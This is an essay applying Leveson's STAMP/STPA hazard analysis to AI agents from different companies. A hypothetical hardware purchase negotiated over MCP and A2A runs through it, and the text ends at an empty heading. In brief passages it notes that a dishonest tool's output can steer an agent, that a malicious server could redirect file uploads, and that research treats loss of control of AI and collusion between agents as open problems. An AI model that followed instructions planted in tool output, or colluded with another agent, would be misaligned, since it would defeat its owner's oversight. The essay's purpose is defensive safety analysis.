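# Safety control structures for AI agents from different organizations with no common designer

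## What is a safety control structure, and what changes when agents have different owners?

A safety control structure is the set of controllers, commands and feedback channels that keep a system out of states that lead to accidents. The term comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents in complex, software-heavy systems developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers have applied her approach to aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and missile defenses. AI agents, a less familiar case, are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as buying, booking or answering customers. Companies have begun to let their agents deal with other companies' agents, so a purchase can run through software that no single organization designed or operates.

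### Safety as a control problem

Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers therefore make each part more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this approach worked well for older electromechanical machines, but argue that it misses accidents in which every part works as specified.

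One of their cases involves the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars ride the ferries with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them ashore. Nothing had broken, but the two systems, which had different owners, didn't work together. In the lecture slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson explains that joining two systems produces a new system with properties that neither had alone. Systems theorists call such properties emergent, and Leveson counts safety among them.

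If safety depends on how parts interact, somebody or something has to control the interactions. In STAMP, a safety control structure enforces safety constraints, which are conditions on the system's behavior that must hold to prevent a given loss. For example, two aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in an offshore well must stay below a safe limit. Accidents happen when the control structure fails to enforce its constraints, which can be because a part breaks, an instruction is missing, or a reading is out of date.

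Anti-skid braking on an airliner shows a single control loop at work. Sensors measure how fast the wheels are turning and send the speeds as feedback to the controller, which is the brake control unit. The unit uses the speeds to update its process model, which is a controller's picture of the current state of whatever it controls. The relevant part of that picture here is whether the aircraft is skidding. If it is, the unit's decision rule calls for pulsing the brakes, and the unit sends that command, a control action, to the hydraulics. The wheels regain their grip, the sensors send new speeds, and the loop begins again. A control action can also be something that moves no machinery, such as a permission or a spending limit.

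Many accidents start with a process model that no longer matches the world. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way. Its descent engines had to stop as soon as sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software's process model therefore showed that the spacecraft had landed, and the software issued the correct command for that state, shutting the engines down 40 meters above the surface.

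Real systems stack these loops in levels. In commercial aviation, a regulator oversees manufacturers and airlines, and an airline gives its crews operating procedures. Air traffic controllers send the crew clearances, the crew sets the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the elevators and ailerons. The same party can control the level below while the level above controls it, and reports travel back up. Leveson includes government regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and self-interest among the forms of control at the upper levels, so the theory covers institutions as well as machines.

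In a control structure diagram, a higher position means more authority. Leveson and Thomas note that authority does not guarantee obedience, since to keep the flight safe a pilot may refuse an instruction from air traffic control. They also distinguish control from the ability to provoke a response. A pilot who declares an emergency will make air traffic control react but has no authority over it. Controllers at the same level can exchange information that is neither a command nor feedback, which analysts draw as a horizontal arrow. Much of the traffic between two companies' agents seems to be of this kind.

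### How STPA finds unsafe control

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. It has four steps, which analysts repeat as they learn more about the system.

1. **Define the purpose.** The people with a stake in the system name the losses they will not accept, such as deaths or the leak of private data. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. The wind that carries it towards a city is not, because the plant's engineers cannot control the wind. Turning a hazard around gives a safety constraint: "aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum distance".
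2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw the controllers, control actions and feedback, roughly at first and then in more detail. For each controller they ask what it is responsible for, what it has to know to do that job, and where the knowledge will come from. The drawing alone can expose a controller that gets no feedback, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine.
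3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts ask in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might issue an unsafe control action, for instance because of wrong feedback or a flawed requirement. They also ask how a safe command might go out and have no effect.

The third step rests on a list of four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

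- **Missing:** the crew has armed the automatic brakes, but they do not engage after landing.
- **Wrongly given:** the brakes engage during a normal takeoff.
- **Mistimed:** the brakes engage too many seconds after touchdown.
- **Of the wrong duration:** the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Wrongly given commands include the right command carried out badly, such as braking too weakly on landing or harder on one side than the other. Analysts file commands given in the wrong order under timing. Duration matters only for commands that last, while a single "start" or "stop" signal is checked for coming too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. They also insist that analysts write down the circumstances every time, because whether braking is safe depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off.

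The evidence for STPA is favorable, though most of it comes from Leveson and her collaborators. She reports an experiment on a nuclear plant that compared STPA with four older methods. Two graduate students did the work in two weeks, and only STPA found an accident that had happened at the plant but that they hadn't been told about. According to Leveson, all of the hundreds of comparisons have favored STPA, and a record that uniform calls for some caution. Her Navy case is harder to dismiss. Her group analyzed the positioning system of some escort vessels that had collided in testing, and an admiral rejected the findings, saying the Navy's existing method had worked for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, the system ran into a submarine in a scenario the analysis had described.

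These systems had someone who could act on the findings or ignore them. Agents with different owners may have no such person, so it is important to know whether STAMP needs one.

### Agents and the protocols that connect them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a program in which a large language model works in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats. A program that answers a prompt once does not qualify. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. An owner can also insert approval checkpoints in the harness. Further software supplies tools and memory.

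An agent resembles the controller in Leveson's control loop. It issues control actions to the things it works on and receives feedback from them, and it is itself the controlled process of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. Its process model is, in effect, whatever its working text and memory hold about the task. An important difference is that an engineer can read the rule that determines when a brake unit pulses the brakes, whereas an agent's plan takes shape while it runs. Reid and colleagues also note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter what a language model does.

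Two open standards let agents reach beyond their owner's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents and other language-model applications a standard way to connect to outside tools and data sources, so developers need not write a new connector for each one. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Granados (2026) reported in September, in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, that the latest version is dated July 28, 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents discover one another and hand over tasks. Each agent's owner publishes an agent card, a document that lists the agent's identity, its skills and what others need to access it. How much authority either kind of connection carries is a separate question.

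### One owner, a shared framework, or no common authority

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They describe three arrangements.

In what they call singular governance, one organization governs every agent. An insurer's internal claims pipeline would be an example. The company sets each agent's goals and permissions, runs the medium they communicate through, can log what every agent does, and can stop any of them. In STAMP's terms, the control structure has a single controller at the top. The agents can still fail badly, for instance by passing an error from one to the next, but the organization that suffers the failure also has the means to find it and change the design.

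Federated governance begins when several organizations put agents into one environment under a shared framework, a binding agreement with its own infrastructure. The participants may write the terms together, or a mediating party such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

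Even so, each company has much less control than if it ran everything itself. It cannot configure, command or stop the other organization's agent. It also loses most of its feedback, because it cannot inspect that agent's design or current state, and each organization's logs end at its own boundary unless the framework joins them. Once its own agent has committed it to a deal or sent data across, the company cannot undo this alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which move at human speed. No participant can test the combined system alone, because each has only its own part. The company keeps full control of its own agents, plus whatever controls the framework enforces on everybody.

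In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure, and their owners share no framework, agreement or authority, so the control structure loses its upper controller. Nobody can require every agent to carry an identity, order a harmful agent shut down wherever it runs, or settle a dispute under rules that both sides accepted in advance. A company may not know which organization is behind the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Owners can voluntarily adopt common standards, but these cover only those who adopt them. Reid and colleagues therefore advise a company to treat any counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

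They also maintain that a company enters the second or third arrangement by choosing where to deploy. Their own warning about customers is hard to reconcile with this claim. A company may build a service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system, until a customer sends their own agent to talk to it. The system then contains an agent that the company does not govern and did not choose to include.

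As of mid-2026, encounters between agents with different owners were not yet routine. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, and those with customer-facing agents kept them to narrow tasks. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but people negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard a deal with agents on both sides as a near-term extension of systems that already work.

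### Three companies and a purchase

The running example is an invented deal of that kind. Company A wants to buy server hardware and authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates over A2A for several days with Company B's sales agent. To judge the offers, it uses MCP to consult a price-lookup tool run by Company C. Partway through the negotiation, a manager at Company A lowers the limit to $10,000.

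The changed limit is adapted from a hypothetical example by Reid and colleagues, set in an online marketplace with several sellers. A buyer entered $20,000 when it meant $10,000, then corrected the figure in its permission system while its agent was still bargaining. Company C and its tool are additions to their example.

Company A is the principal of the purchasing agent, and Company B, A's counterparty in the deal, is the principal of the sales agent. Company C takes no part in the negotiation but runs a tool that returns a price when an agent queries it. A's manager decides what the purchasing agent may spend, B decides what the sales agent may offer, and C decides how its tool works. None of the three can give orders to the other two.

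## Does STAMP need a designer for the whole system?

STAMP can explain an accident in a system that nobody designed as a whole. Preventing one is harder, because STPA turns hazards into requirements that somebody has to adopt. A factory owner can adopt them and an aviation regulator can impose them, but nobody has that authority over Companies A, B and C.

### Describing a control structure and designing one

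Commercial aviation is evidence that STAMP does not need a single designer, although many of Leveson's examples are machines with a manufacturer. Manufacturers design the aircraft, airlines write procedures, and national authorities direct the traffic. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on applying her approach to healthcare, describes air transportation as a constantly adapting system in which the aircraft are a small part. She adds that many of the system's most effective safety improvements came in its social and organizational parts. However, aviation also has authorities that can impose a rule on both sides of most dangerous interactions.

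Analysts can use STAMP to study an accident even if nobody designed the whole system. They work out who controlled what, what each controller knew, and why the constraints did not hold. Leveson describes a real case at a hospital that had begun performing a new kind of surgery, which required a particular medication beforehand. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, no harm had followed, and nobody told her that this surgery was different. The handoff between physician and nurse did not cover the medication, and the electronic health record did not specify who should give it. Everyone thought someone else was giving it, and there was no procedure to check. After the third omission, analysts using Leveson's approach traced it to these gaps rather than only to the nurse. Nobody seems to have planned this mixture of habits, records and handoffs as a way of controlling the hazard, but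 the analysts could still describe it.

The hospital could also act on the findings, because it ran both the handoff and the records. If the physician and the nurse had worked for two companies with no agreement between them, the description would have been just as accurate, but each company could have changed only its own half.

To design a control structure, an analyst has to draw a boundary around the system, and someone needs the authority to impose the resulting requirements. Both are difficult for Company A. Its analysts could treat Company B's sales agent as part of the system or as part of its surroundings, like the wind around a power plant. If they leave the agent outside, they can run STPA as usual, with A as the only designer, and assume the worst about what the agent will do. Every requirement will then apply to A. If they include the agent, they can look for hazards in how A's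 and B's agents interact, but some requirements will apply to B, which has no duty to accept them.

### Leveson on systems that nobody designed as a whole

Leveson uses "engineered" broadly, for any combination of components, including people, that someone created to perform a useful function together. This includes procedures, policies, information systems and organizational structures, whether or not the people who made them thought of the work as engineering. She leaves the treatment of disease to medicine, but says that the process of delivering care "is designed and is therefore engineered."

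That claim is about the parts of healthcare. She writes that the overall healthcare system "itself needs to be designed or engineered," meaning that the parts already have designers and the whole ought to have one. Similarly, in her account of accidents, she holds that people must design the entire system of humans, organizations and machines to prevent hazards, and in one place she explains the safety control structure as "the designed controls."

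Leveson describes past reforms of American healthcare as uncoordinated and piecemeal. She cites a 2014 government report that credited significant safety gains to changes in the overall structure, such as new payment incentives and better sharing of information. No single organization owns American healthcare, but governments and insurers can change the terms on which many hospitals work. When a system has no designer, Leveson thinks someone with this kind of influence should take on the role. That may be good advice for policymakers, but it is less helpful to a company whose agent already deals with strangers, because nobody has comparable influence over an open environment.

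A known design matters even more in Leveson's dispute with Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who calls his approach Safety-II. Hollnagel advises accident investigators to reconstruct how the work normally succeeds, then ask how ordinary variations in it could have led to a loss. Leveson, who has taken part in many investigations, cannot see the use of this. She replies that investigators already know why brakes usually stop a car, because people designed them to. Her answer works for brakes, but no specification describes how a negotiation between two companies' agents normally goes, and neither company can inspect the other's agent. Someone investigating a bad deal would probably have to study ordinary deals first, so Hollnagel's approach seems better suited to that case than hers.

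### Where agents fit among systems of systems

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) reserves the term "system of systems" for assemblies whose parts can do useful work on their own. The owners of the parts must also actually run them separately, at least partly for their own purposes. Complexity and geographic spread are not criteria. Company B's sales agent meets both requirements, since it would keep selling to other customers if A stopped dealing with it.

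Maier then sorted these systems by their central authority into three classes: directed, collaborative and virtual. Later writers added the acknowledged class.

| Class | Central authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Runs the whole for set purposes, and members normally defer to it | Most integrated air defense networks |
| Acknowledged | Has a recognized manager and goals, but the members' owners keep control of their own systems | A program office linking military systems that have separate budgets |
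| Collaborative | Works out common standards but cannot compel members to follow them | The Internet |
| Virtual | None, and no agreed purpose either | The World Wide Web, national economies |

The practical difference is who can order a change. According to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes in its members. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, the members' owners decide on changes.

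Agents that meet over open protocols with no shared framework belong in Maier's virtual class. Maier classed the Internet as collaborative because the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, works out protocols but has no power to enforce them. Any enforcement comes from the large service providers, which can refuse to carry traffic that breaks the rules. He classed the Web, which runs on top of the Internet, as virtual because sites follow its standards at their own discretion and users keep finding purposes for it that nobody planned. MCP and A2A resemble the Internet's standards in that owners adopt them by choice, but the dealings between agents are more like the Web. Company A wants cheap hardware, Company B wants a good price, and no central body sets a purpose for them or for C's tool.

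A shared framework moves agents out of the virtual class, but it is harder to say which class they move into. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, prefers to classify systems by governance. In his federated class, the owners join a voluntary body that represents all of them and makes binding decisions. His coalitions have no such body, but managers cooperate informally, for example by not changing the format of a data feed without notice. An online marketplace doesn't fit any class well. Its operator can expel a seller, which is more power than the center of a collaborative system has. It can also write the rules without giving the sellers a vote, which a federated body could not do. The acknowledged class is perhaps the nearest.

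Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one overestimate their control and count on cooperation that will not reliably happen. The manager of a directed system can, at least to an extent, require members to act against their own interests, which members of a collaborative system are unlikely to do. His example is a battle management system shared by several military services, where command procedures that secure cooperation within one service may not be enough across all of them. He also discusses the mistake of treating a system of systems as a single system, or the reverse. The International Space Station was hard to classify because separate national agencies were building parts that depended closely on one another. The station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, but the overall organization had limited influence over whether that component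 would arrive on time, or at all. A company that builds a critical process around another company's agent is in a similar position.

Maier advises designers of such systems to concentrate on the interfaces, since they control little else. What the interfaces leave out therefore matters. Outside developers could add telephone calls to the Internet without anyone's permission, but they could not guarantee call quality because the Internet's basic protocols make only a best effort to deliver data. Safety constraints between agents may run into the same difficulty.

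### Deriving requirements for separately owned trucks

*Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking* (Axelsson and Kobetski, 2018) adapts STAMP to systems of systems and tries the result on truck platoons. In a platoon, a person drives the lead truck and the others follow closely under automated control to save fuel. The trucks can be different brands, and each can leave and drive alone. The industry's safety standard concentrates on the individual vehicle, so it gives little guidance on hazards that arise between vehicles.

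Their control model has three levels. The bottom level contains the trucks and drivers, and any equipment or software each truck needs for platooning. The middle level is a coordinator that helps trucks find one another and restricts platooning when road conditions are bad. The top level contains the trucks' owners and producers, the organization that sets the standard for mixed-brand platoons, and the organization that operates the coordinator.

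The analysis begins with a written description of how the platoon should work. The analysts use it to list only the losses that come from being in a platoon, because each owner remains responsible for the hazards its truck would have outside one. One such loss is an injury to someone in the platoon. The corresponding hazard is that trucks drive too close together, so the constraint is that consecutive trucks must always keep enough distance to avoid a collision.

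Next the analysts build the control model. They need the owners' help because some of the necessary knowledge is proprietary. They then check each control action against the hazards. For example, if a following truck accelerates when the gap is already at its lower limit, the gap becomes too short. A wrong reading from its distance sensor could cause the truck to accelerate. The analysts therefore require every truck to check its distance sensor against a second source and return control to the driver if the two disagree.

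The distance rule is a joint constraint, meaning that whether it holds depends on several owners' machines together. The sensor rule is a local constraint, which one owner can enforce by monitoring its own machine and blocking actions that would break the rule. Turning joint constraints into local ones is probably the most useful thing the method offers agent owners, because a company can adopt a local constraint without anyone else's consent.

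The conversion does not always work. In another of Axelsson and Kobetski's examples, the platoon fails to save fuel because the gaps grow too long, which can happen when the lead truck accelerates harder than a heavier follower can manage. They suggest that the trucks line up from the slowest to accelerate at the front to the fastest at the back. Alternatively, a follower that cannot keep up could report this, and the lead truck would have to ease off. No truck can do either alone, because someone has to set the order or the lead truck has to hold back for another owner's truck.

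Axelsson and Kobetski expect each truck's developers to add the requirements to those they already work from. Requirements that do not belong to a single truck go to the coordinator. Their general model also includes an organization that owns the system of systems. The extension therefore divides the work among many owners but keeps one organization above them to commission the analysis and distribute the results.

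*Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (Axelsson, 2020) later described difficulties with the method. The method requires a clear description of the system, which independent owners first have to agree on, and they may withhold details for commercial reasons. Analysts then either guess or wait until the design is harder to influence. The control diagram is also static, while groups of members form and dissolve. Members may put their own benefit ahead of the shared goals, so Axelsson adds incentives to the possible remedies, alongside new controllers and new duties for existing ones.

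He also proposes continuous monitoring, in which members supply operating data to a shared model that raises an alarm when conditions leave the expected range. The alarm goes to the owners of the system of systems, who revise the requirements. An open environment would have no such owners to receive it.

Applying the method to the hardware purchase gives similar results. Suppose the hazard is a binding order above A's current limit. A's agent might accept an offer of $15,000 after the manager has lowered the limit to $10,000, because its working text still contains the old figure. A can require its agent to look up the limit immediately before accepting an offer. It would also help if B's agent confirmed an order with A's permission system before treating it as binding. STPA can produce both requirements, but A can adopt only the lookup.

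### STPA for AI has begun with a single controller

Barrett and his coauthors have started to adapt STPA to AI, beginning with a simpler system, a basic loop in which human controllers oversee a process that contains the AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to this loop to catalogue ways people could lose control of an AI system. In their December paper, they list systems with multiple AI agents and systems with no single controller among the cases they have not yet fully addressed. They also exclude harms that arise between separate AI systems, such as collusion between their agents, and cases in which an AI is itself the automated controller. A purchase negotiated by A's and B's agents falls under most of these cases.

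Barrett and colleagues do not claim that STPA would fail in such cases. They do consider that a very advanced AI might be uncontrollable, so that no effective control structure could exist. They suggest that modeling the system might still be worthwhile because it could help designers see that they should not build it. A company could use STPA in the same way before connecting an agent to an open environment. If the company finds a serious hazard and every remedy depends on strangers, it has a reason not to connect the agent.

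### The case for control from many centers

Researchers in another tradition doubt that a complex system needs an overall designer. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centers of decision. They argued that independent governments could work together coherently through competition and contracts, with central ways of settling disputes as a fallback, although reformers saw the overlapping cities and districts as a mess. Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that wrote and policed their own rules for shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems.

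David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, brought a similar idea to safety. Resilience engineering studies how systems cope with events that their designers did not foresee. Woods argues that every unit, whether a hospital ward or a power company, can adapt only so far before events overwhelm it. Its survival then depends on neighboring units that can lend it capacity, sometimes setting back their own goals. He also warns that units can each adapt sensibly to local conditions and still work at cross-purposes. Leveson similarly describes accidents in which every part works as specified.

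In criticizing this family of approaches, Leveson focuses on Hollnagel and on the theory of high reliability organizations, which attributes the good safety records of some hazardous operations to features such as culture and redundancy. She finds Hollnagel's terms too vague to use. For example, a chemical plant can meet its production quota, which counts as something going right, while poisoning its surroundings. She also thinks past success is a poor guide to safety. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose.

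Her most relevant objection is that adaptable people can recover from a hazard only if the system lets them see the problem in time and intervene. The operators at Fukushima were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and they lost both their instruments and the means to respond. Similarly, Company A could notice within a minute that its agent had overspent and still have no way to withdraw the order.

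Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute air traffic control's safety record to its design, although believers in decentralized safety often cite it as an example. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it mattered. On this explanation, local autonomy is safe because someone designed the boundaries well. Dulac and colleagues also point out that safety was the main purpose of most of the organizations that the reliability researchers studied, so their members could easily agree on priorities. Two companies negotiating a price do not share a common purpose of this kind.

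A defender of polycentric control can reply that boundaries need designers but that no designer has to control the rest. On the Internet, for example, each router makes its own forwarding decisions from incomplete information, and no central authority directs the traffic. But Maier observes that the protocols rely on good intentions, which leaves the network vulnerable to members that misbehave, and that the network is poor at excluding those that refuse to cooperate. Central control did not guarantee reliability either, since the telephone network had widespread blackouts.

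Leveson's objections to Hollnagel do not refute much of Woods's argument. She defines resilience as the ability of a whole system to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens, and several independent controllers could in principle do that together. The main disagreement is about who sets the constraints and who steps in when cooperation fails. Vincent Ostrom and his coauthors relied on central means of settling disputes when cooperation failed. Polycentric control as they described it is therefore closer to a shared framework than to an open environment, and it offers little reassurance to companies whose agents interact without such a framework.

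### Which parts of STAMP survive

Analysts can still use STAMP to explain accidents. An analyst who can see both companies' records can trace a bad deal to missing feedback or an outdated process model, whoever owns the agents. The main difficulty is getting both sets of records.

Any company can still name the losses it will not accept and check its own agent's control actions for the four ways they can be unsafe. Its diagram of the control structure will be less complete, though. Company A can draw its own part in detail, but it doesn't know what is inside company B's agent, and most of the arrows between the two companies carry information instead of commands. A may also need a new diagram when it deals with a new counterparty.

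Assigning requirements changes the most when there is no common designer. A designer with authority can write a requirement and assign it to someone. When the agents have separate owners, each requirement needs an owner willing to adopt it, a reason for that owner to comply, and a way for the other owners to check compliance. Maier's rule is that the designers of a system that depends on voluntary cooperation must build in the incentives to cooperate. He praises the group behind the MPEG video standards for specifying only how to decompress a video, which was enough to make products work together and left companies free to compete on compression. A comparable standard for agents might specify how an agent proves that it has the authority to place an order, but not how it bargains.

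The greatest loss without a common designer is the check that the requirements cover the whole system. In a full STPA, one team can go through every constraint and ask which controller is responsible for it. When A and B analyze their own agents separately, A may assume that B's agent will verify the spending limit while B assumes that A's agent already has, much as everyone in Leveson's hospital example thought someone else was giving the medication.

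## What control do MCP and A2A give one organization over another's agent?

In the hardware purchase, A's agent queries C's price tool over MCP and negotiates with B's sales agent over A2A. Under either protocol, a company can ask another company's software to do something and see a limited set of replies, but it can neither inspect the other agent nor compel the other side to act.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states obligations in terms that many Internet standards share. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, and "MAY" an option. According to the overview page of the edition before the July 2026 revision, the words have this force only in capitals. The capitals matter for the rules on consent, because a lower-case "must" has only its ordinary English meaning.

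### An MCP tool call from discovery to result

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the language model, the client is the connector inside the host, and the server offers the tools. Company A runs the host and the client, and Company C runs the server that offers the price lookup. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification's section on tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without a person choosing each one.

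First, A's client requests the list of tools. C's server has to answer, but C decides what is on the list. C can change the list over time and show different tools to callers with different credentials. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. C can add annotations, which are short claims about the tool's behavior. A does not see the code, the source of the prices or the date of their last update, so its process model of the tool consists of what C chooses to write about it.

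A's information about C's tools can also go out of date. A's client may reuse the tool list for a period that C's server suggests. A server that supports change notices "SHOULD" send one to clients that have subscribed, but the notice covers only changes to the list. If C rewrites the code behind an unchanged description, A cannot detect the change through the protocol.

A's client can query a server for its identity and capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July revisions, requires every server to answer this query. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained on release day that clients do not have to send it. C also supplies the answer itself. Two servers can use the same name, so clients "SHOULD NOT" rely on names to tell them apart.

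On consent, the page on tools recommends that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, but it does not prescribe how an application should involve that person. The earlier overview is firmer and says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, this "must" is in lower case, and the same page says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Approval happens entirely within Company A, and C cannot tell whether anyone gave it. A purchasing agent that works for several days will probably make most of its calls with nobody watching.

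Even a person who is watching an agent may approve an action without knowing all its details. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project published a draft extension for moving files between companies. The host gets the user's approval before the file's destination is known, and a malicious server could then direct the upload to a public address. The draft recommends that hosts keep a list of permitted destinations, but the maintainers have not decided whether to require this. When no user is present, approval depends on the agent's policy.

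A's client then sends the call, naming the tool and supplying the inputs. C's server "MUST" validate the inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize the outputs. It can refuse with an error or reply that it needs more information, such as a username. A's client decides whether to provide it and repeats the call. Before July, servers could send such requests unprompted. Now they can send them only in reply to a call, which gives A more control because its side starts every exchange apart from the notices it has subscribed to.

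If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request. Repeating a price lookup does no harm, but if a tool that places orders has already carried out the first request, the second would buy the hardware again. One of the annotations marks tools that are safe to repeat, but A would be relying on C's claim about its own tool.

Finally, C returns the result as text, images, links or structured data. If C declared an output format, the result "MUST" match it and A's client "SHOULD" check that it does. This check would catch a word where a number belongs, but not a year-old price. The result also enters the model's working text, which gives a dishonest tool owner a way to influence the agent.

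A therefore controls which servers its agent may use, which calls it sends and what happens to the answers. A's control over C is like a customer's, in that A can stop using C's server. A timeout, which clients "SHOULD" implement, ends A's wait for an answer, but C's server may keep working on the request.

### An A2A task from agent card to result

A2A connects agents whose owners do not want to show each other how the agents work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles. Under this principle, agents rely on each other's claimed capabilities and the messages they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

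Company B first publishes an agent card at a standard address on its website. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, describes each skill on the card as a name, tags and examples, with no shared definitions. A card might list "server sales" without indicating whether the agent can grant a discount or bind B to a contract. There is also no standard registry of agents, so A must already know B's address or rely on a catalog it has chosen.

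A's agent then authenticates, using a method that the card names. This step mainly gives B control over A, since B decides which callers may send requests and what they may see. A caller needs permission to see a task, and knowing the task's ID should not be enough. B can also keep a fuller version of the card for authenticated callers.

Next, A's agent sends a message asking for a quotation. B's agent can open a task, which has an ID and moves through a set of states. *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026) lists eight states, including submitted, working, rejected and completed. A's agent can follow the task by checking its state at intervals, by keeping a connection open for updates, or by registering an address to which B's agent sends notices. A notice can arrive more than once, so A's software has to recognize repeats. Otherwise, if a notice of a completed order triggers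 a payment, a repeat could trigger a second payment.

These reports last only as long as B stores them. Ghumare warns that the standard setup keeps tasks in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts unless the owner connects a database. A has no obvious way to find out whether B has connected one until a task disappears.

B's agent can also pause the task and ask for authorization by moving it to a state called "auth required" and explaining what it needs. A's agent can supply this, negotiate, refuse, or pass the request to its own principal. Moving to this state does not itself authorize anything, and a credential that A provides during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. Credentials should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read the conversation.

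A's agent can ask to cancel a task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, describes the effect: "If supported one should expect no more task updates for the task". An agent may therefore not support cancellation. If it does, A can expect updates to stop, but the reference doesn't commit B to returning a payment or recalling a shipment. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that the new version defines more precisely when an agent allows cancellation and how the task's state changes. B's side still decides whether to cancel, so A's message is a request rather than a command, and a control diagram would show it as one of Leveson's horizontal arrows.

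A successful task ends with an artifact, A2A's term for the work's output, such as a quotation or an order confirmation. A receives the document but not the reasoning behind it. B's agent may have used other companies' tools or handed part of the work to another agent. Ghumare notes that developers complain that each layer keeps its own records, so nobody gets a single trace of the whole job.

### What A can know about B's agent

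An A2A client gets the other agent's card, a task ID and the states the task passes through, which is very little feedback for a controller. It does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, according to an introduction to A2A from the Agentic AI Foundation.

Suppose A's agent is about to accept an offer. It could do so more safely if it knew which price and quantity B's agent has on record, whether that agent has authority to bind B, and whether it has started anything it cannot undo, such as ordering stock. A's agent can't learn any of this from the state "working". It has to infer it from the conversation, and a language model that guesses wrong will usually continue as if it had guessed right.

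Another problem is that in A2A, every report on B's agent comes from that agent. If it has misread the quantity, its status reports will repeat the mistake, even if it is honest. In anti-skid braking, by contrast, the aircraft's designers chose the sensors and put them on the wheels. Axelsson and Kobetski's trucks had to check each distance reading against a second source. A's nearest equivalents are a confirmation from B's ordinary sales system, a bank record or the delivery itself, but most of these arrive after the commitment.

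Opacity also protects A, because a seller who knew that A's limit was $10,000 would have little reason to offer $8,000. But it also prevents B's agent from noticing when A's agent is still working from the old limit of $20,000. Agents that share only messages have less chance to catch each other's mistakes than two people negotiating in a room.

The authorization pause could solve part of this problem. Before recording a binding order for $15,000, B's agent could pause the task and ask for approval. A's agent would pass the request to the permission system, which would check it against the current limit and refuse. B would learn that A had declined the order, but not what the limit was. The two companies would enforce a joint constraint without inspecting each other's agents. However, although A2A provides the message for requesting approval, B decides when to send it.

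Rules that protect confidentiality can also make the process model inaccurate. Ghumare advises developers to give the same answer when a task does not exist and when the caller may not see it, so that strangers can't discover which IDs are real. If A moves its agent to a new account that has no permission to view an old negotiation task, B's system replies as though the task never existed. A's agent could reasonably start the negotiation again and end up with two orders. The rule makes sense for security, but someone has to analyze how it affects legitimate callers.

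The principle of opaque execution does not forbid disclosure. Its wording is "without needing to share", so two companies could agree to exchange more, such as the terms each agent currently has on record, but they would have to arrange this themselves.

### What the texts require, recommend and leave open

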